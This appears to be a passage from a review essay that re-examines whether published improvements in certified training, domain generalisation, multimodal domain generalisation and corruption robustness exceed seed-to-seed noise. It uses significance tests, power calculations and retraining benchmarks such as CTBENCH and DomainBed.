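The small test set is a weaker objection. In Le and Cao's split-half check on the Mars images, the correlation r ranged from 0.31 to 0.83, depending on ε. The standard formula for split-test reliability, 2r/(1 + r), implies that roughly half to nine-tenths of the variance would remain with unlimited inputs. This rough estimate supports their view that more test data wouldn't remove the problem.

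The main difficulty is that these networks were trained in the ordinary way, whereas the surveyed papers propose ways to make networks easier to certify. Networks made with those methods tolerate much larger perturbations. On digits, researchers usually test them at ε = 0.1 and 0.3, at least 12 times the sizes in the table, and certify over 90 per cent of inputs. The spread across seeds for ordinary networks at a tiny ε is therefore a poor guide to the spread for easier-to-certify networks.

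### What happened when others retrained the methods

*CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2024) is a better guide. Its authors retrained six certified-training methods with the same architecture and verifier, and tuned them carefully. Papers in this field often copy published scores for competing methods because certification takes a lot of computation, even when those scores came from a different verifier or time limit. Mao and colleagues also found errors in how existing code handled batch normalisation, a standard step that rescales a network's internal signals.

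The oldest of the six methods, interval bound propagation (IBP), computes the range of values each layer could produce under any allowed perturbation of the input, and trains the network on the worst-case loss within those ranges. A recent one, MTL-IBP, minimises a weighted average of that loss and the loss under an ordinary attack. The table shows MTL-IBP's lead over IBP in certified accuracy, in percentage points.

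| Data set and ε | Published lead | Lead after retraining | Typical gap between published and retrained scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits, 0.1 | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.24 |
| MNIST digits, 0.3 | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 10.39 | 8.42 | 1.97 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 0.47 | 0.13 | 0.41 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 8.22 | 7.91 | 2.04 |

The last column is the root-mean-square difference between each method's published and retrained scores, over all six methods. It is a rough estimate of the standard error of a difference between two single runs, and is probably too high because different teams trained the networks with different settings as well as different seeds.

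By that measure, the leads of 8 points are about four standard errors. The three leads of half a point were at most two standard errors, and after retraining they shrank to about a tenth of a point, or roughly ten images in a test set of 10,000.

The same column also shows that Le and Cao's figures barely apply to these networks. If single runs had a standard deviation of 11.8 points, published and retrained scores would typically differ by about 17 points. Across all 30 pairs, the typical difference was 1.3 points and the largest was 4.2. Teams that publish only their best seeds could make the scores look more consistent than they are, but hardly by enough to explain this gap.

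Mao and colleagues retrained methods introduced in two of the 11 papers in Le and Cao's survey, so those two gains can be checked directly. One method is SABR, which applies IBP to a small region around the most damaging perturbation an attack can find. Its gain in the survey is 7.26 points, and after retraining it still led IBP by 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 at the smaller ε. The other is CROWN-IBP, which calculates tighter bounds and has the largest gain in the survey, 9.85 points. After retraining, a later version of it was behind IBP in two of the five settings and never more than 2.3 points ahead. Its advantage shrank mainly because other researchers had by then found better ways to initialise and regularise IBP. Running more seeds in the original paper would not have shown this.

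### Domain generalisation: ERM is hard to beat

DomainBed, the benchmark introduced by *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, had a similar effect on research into domain generalization in 2020. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that their version of ERM beat the best published result on all four data sets where they compared the two. On PACS, which mixes photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, it scored 85.7 per cent against a published 84.5. They attribute this mostly to a larger network, stronger data augmentation and careful tuning.

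They then ran eight specialised methods under the same conditions. When they chose checkpoints and settings using data like the training data, the best method averaged 67.2 per cent over seven data sets, against 67.0 for ERM. No method beat ERM's average by more than one percentage point under any of three selection rules.

Their table gives standard errors over three repetitions, which is enough to apply Welch's test to each data set. Excluding the two data sets built from handwritten digits, where many of the standard errors round to zero, leaves 40 comparisons with ERM. The only significant gain is on VLCS, where DANN, which trains a network to hide which domain an image came from, scored 1.3 points higher than ERM (p ≈ 0.04). If no method differed from ERM, 40 tests would produce about one such gain by chance. Four losses are significant, all on DomainNet, the largest data set, where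 GroupDRO scored 7.5 points below ERM.

With three repetitions and standard errors of about 0.5 points on PACS, DomainBed's comparison had 80 per cent power only for gains of about 2.7 points or more. DomainBed shows that large gains over a well-tuned ERM were absent, but it would probably not have detected a true gain of 1 point on PACS.

### The same question in hospitals

Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2021) repeated the exercise with medical data in *An Empirical Framework for Domain Generalization in Clinical Settings*. They trained networks on chest X-rays from two American collections, tested them on a Spanish one, and compared seven specialised methods with ERM. The score is the probability that a network gives a random patient with the disease a higher risk than a random patient without it. They repeated the data split and the search for settings five times, so the spread in scores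 includes more than seed noise.

The most promising result was CORAL's on pneumonia detection, where it scored 0.756 ± 0.007 and ERM scored 0.718 ± 0.053. CORAL penalizes differences between hospitals in the mean and covariance of a network's internal features. Welch's interval for the gain of 0.038 is −0.028 to 0.104 (p ≈ 0.18). Across two tasks, detecting pneumonia alone and predicting eight diagnoses at once, none of the 14 comparisons with ERM shows a significant gain and five show a significant loss.

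CORAL's mean gain is within the noise, but its scores varied much less, and that difference may be real. CORAL may therefore still be attractive to someone who will train only one network. The other method's standard deviation was 7.6 times as large, which would be very unlikely if both methods varied equally and their scores were normally distributed. When Zhang and colleagues chose settings using a separate hospital collection, CORAL again varied less, though the ratio fell to 2.7.

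Artificial tests on intensive-care records did show gains. In one, the networks received an extra input that matched the correct answer about 90 per cent of the time in training but was wrong 90 per cent of the time in testing. ERM relied on this input and scored 0.305, far below the 0.5 expected from guessing. A method called RVP, which penalises differences in error between hospitals, scored 0.399. The gain has p ≈ 0.008, or about 0.06 after correcting for seven methods. It is probably real, but neither model is useful, because a network trained without the misleading input scored about 0.88.

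### A 2-point gain from three seeds

The most recent of these benchmarks is for networks that combine several kinds of input, such as video and sound. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks to compare eight specialised methods with ERM. They tried eleven settings for each method, picked the one that scored best on the training domains, and trained it with two more seeds.

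Dong and colleagues give standard deviations for HAC, a set of clips in which humans, animals and cartoon characters perform the same seven actions. Each network is trained on two of these groups and tested on the third. The best method, MOOSA, which adds training tasks such as predicting one kind of input from another, averaged 70.95 ± 1.26 per cent, while ERM averaged 68.93 ± 1.59 per cent. Dong and colleagues note that the 2.02-point gap is about as large as the standard deviations, and say this supports their view that specialised methods offer only marginal gains.

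Welch's test on the reported figures gives p ≈ 0.16 and a confidence interval of −1.3 to 5.3 points for the difference. If MOOSA were truly 2 points better, a test with three runs per method and this much variation would detect the difference about 20 per cent of the time. Reaching 80 per cent power would take about nine runs per method.

However, the printed standard deviations are probably too large. For ERM, 1.59 is simply the average of the standard deviations for the three test groups (1.78, 1.71 and 1.29), and MOOSA's 1.26 matches in the same way. An average of three scores varies that much only if a seed that is lucky for one group is equally lucky for the other two. Since each test group has its own separately trained network, there is little reason to expect that. If the three vary independently, the result changes:

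| Variation in the three-group average | Standard error of the gain | 95 per cent interval | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| As printed | 1.17 | −1.3 to 5.3 | 0.16 |
| Groups vary independently | 0.69 | 0.5 to 3.6 | 0.015 |

The rankings fit the second row better. With every seed, MOOSA and the method SimMMDG took the first two places, ERM came fifth, sixth or seventh, and the same method came last. Such stable ranks would be surprising if the averages varied by a point and a half from run to run, unless a shared seed raises or lowers all the methods' results together. In that case, a paired analysis would also favour MOOSA.

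MOOSA is the best of eight methods, and correcting for that selection raises the p-value from 0.015 to about 0.12. When Dong and colleagues switched to transformer networks, MOOSA scored 0.9 points below ERM. So there is reasonable evidence only for a small gain with one architecture on one data set.

The paper's verdict of "marginal" fits some of its other results less well. In diagnosing faults in electric motors, MOOSA led ERM by 8.3 points. The paper gives no standard deviation for that comparison, but with three runs per method, the difference would be significant if the standard deviation were below about 3.7 points. On video and sound from people's kitchens, MBCD led by 5.1 points, which would be significant if the standard deviation were below 2.2. In the transformer experiments on the same data, the printed standard deviations for MBCD and ERM were 1.0 and 1.4.

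On HAC, the question may matter little in practice, because CLIP, a model trained on images and captions from the web, scored 91 per cent without training on the task. But on the kitchen data, the web-trained models did much worse than ERM.

### Eight seeds against one baseline

One published gain in corruption robustness comes closer to exceeding seed noise. In *Suppress and Diversify*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) look for first-layer filters whose output changes little when an image is corrupted. Early in training, they keep the most stable half of the layer's filters, replace the rest with flipped, transposed or shuffled copies of that half, and then freeze the layer.

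Yang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 this way with eight seeds. Its accuracy on ImageNet-C was 34.2, 35.1, 34.9, 35.3, 35.4, 35.0, 35.8 and 37.6 per cent, against 32.9 for the baseline. All eight runs beat the baseline, by 2.5 points on average, and the researchers conclude that the gain doesn't come from a lucky initialisation.

That rules out luck in their own runs, but the table gives only one score for the baseline, which could have been an unlucky run. If the baseline varies as much as the new method, the test statistic is

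t = (x̄ − b) / (s√(1 + 1/n)),

where b is the baseline's single score, and x̄ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the n = 8 new runs. The 1 under the root represents the noise in the baseline's one run and contributes eight times as much variance as the new method's mean.

| How the test treats the eight runs and the baseline | p |
|---|---|
| Baseline of 32.9 has no noise | 0.0002 |
| Baseline is one run, as variable as the new method | 0.049 |
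| The same, without the run that scored 37.6 | 0.006 |
| Ranks only | 0.22 |

Including the best run weakens the evidence for a gain because it doubles the estimated standard deviation from 0.5 to 1.0 points. With eight runs of the new method and only one of the baseline, a two-sided rank test can't give a p-value below 0.22, whatever the scores. Seven more baseline runs would have cut the standard error of the gain from 1.06 to 0.50 points.

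The same table has stronger evidence for a loss of accuracy on clean images than for the gain of 2.5 points. Clean accuracy fell by 0.85 points, from 69.2 per cent to an average of 68.35, and the eight runs differed by at most 0.3 points. Allowing for noise in the baseline as before, p is about 0.0008.

Other results in the paper strengthen the case for the gain. Yang and colleagues list ImageNet-C errors for 28 combinations of convolutional network and training recipe, with and without their method, and the method reduced the error in all 28. If it had no effect, the chance that all 28 differences would have the same sign is about one in 134 million. This assumes that the method is the only systematic difference within each pair. A slightly different training setup for the baselines, for example, could bias all the comparisons in the same direction. Even so, the improvement is hard to attribute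 to seeds.

Their comparisons between versions of the method are much weaker. They tried six ways of altering the copied filters, which scored between 34.9 and 35.6 per cent, and adopted the highest-scoring one. Six runs of a single version would typically span 2.5 points if the standard deviation were 1.0, and about 1.3 points if it were 0.5. The differences between the six are therefore well within seed noise. Many papers have ablation tables like this, with one run per row and gaps of a few tenths of a point, and seed noise probably misleads readers most often there.

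### What share can be defended?

The table counts comparisons in which the new method's gain exceeds the noise, without correcting for the number of methods. For certified training, a gain instead counts if it is at least twice the gap between published and retrained scores. The last two rows come from studies in earlier sections.

| Area | Comparison | Gains outside the noise |
|---|---|---|
| Certified training | Four recent methods against IBP in five settings, Mao and colleagues | 5 of 20 |
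| Domain generalisation | Eight methods against ERM on five data sets, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* | 1 of 40 |
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital | Seven methods against ERM on two tasks, Zhang and colleagues | 0 of 14 |
| Actions by humans, animals and cartoons | Eight methods against ERM, Dong and colleagues | 0 of 8 as printed, 2 of 8 if test groups vary independently |
| Texture and shape | The Debiased method against ERM, Kalischek and colleagues | 6 of 7 |
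| Worst-case errors on generated images | One method against four baselines on four tasks, Nugent and Deng | 13 of 16 with five runs |

The first four rows are retests under equal conditions, and the overall share is low. The last two rows each follow a single method that did well, so they show that clear gains exist but give little evidence of how common they are. Similarly, Rai and Kurmi's gains from their attention term were significant (p just below 0.05) even with a sample of only four training objectives.

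None of these fractions measures how many published gains are real. Three of the four retests used three to five repetitions per method, too few to detect most gains of a point or two, so some of the undetected gains are probably real. The few gains of that size that reach significance are likely to be overestimates. The retests also replaced weak baselines with well-tuned ones, which can remove an advantage that was real against the original baseline and not due to seed noise.

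The evidence here is too limited to estimate what share of published gains in accuracy under attack fall within seed noise. Mao and colleagues compared two methods of adversarial training, which trains a network on attacked images. The newer method, EDAC, was more accurate under attack by 6.6 points on CIFAR-10 at the larger ε and by 1.2 points on digits at ε = 0.3. In the other three settings, the two methods differed by at most 0.02 points. With one run per method, the 6.6-point gain would exceed seed noise if the standard deviation across seeds were below about 2.4 points.

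These audits don't give a figure for worst-group accuracy either, which is a network's accuracy on the group of examples it handles worst. GroupDRO was designed to raise worst-group accuracy, but DomainBed scored it on average accuracy in new domains. The audits also leave out robust reinforcement learning, which trains agents to cope with changes such as a heavier robot or a slippery floor. Scores there depend on the worst conditions an agent meets, and reinforcement learning is already known for large differences between seeds, so the shares in the table can't be extended to it.
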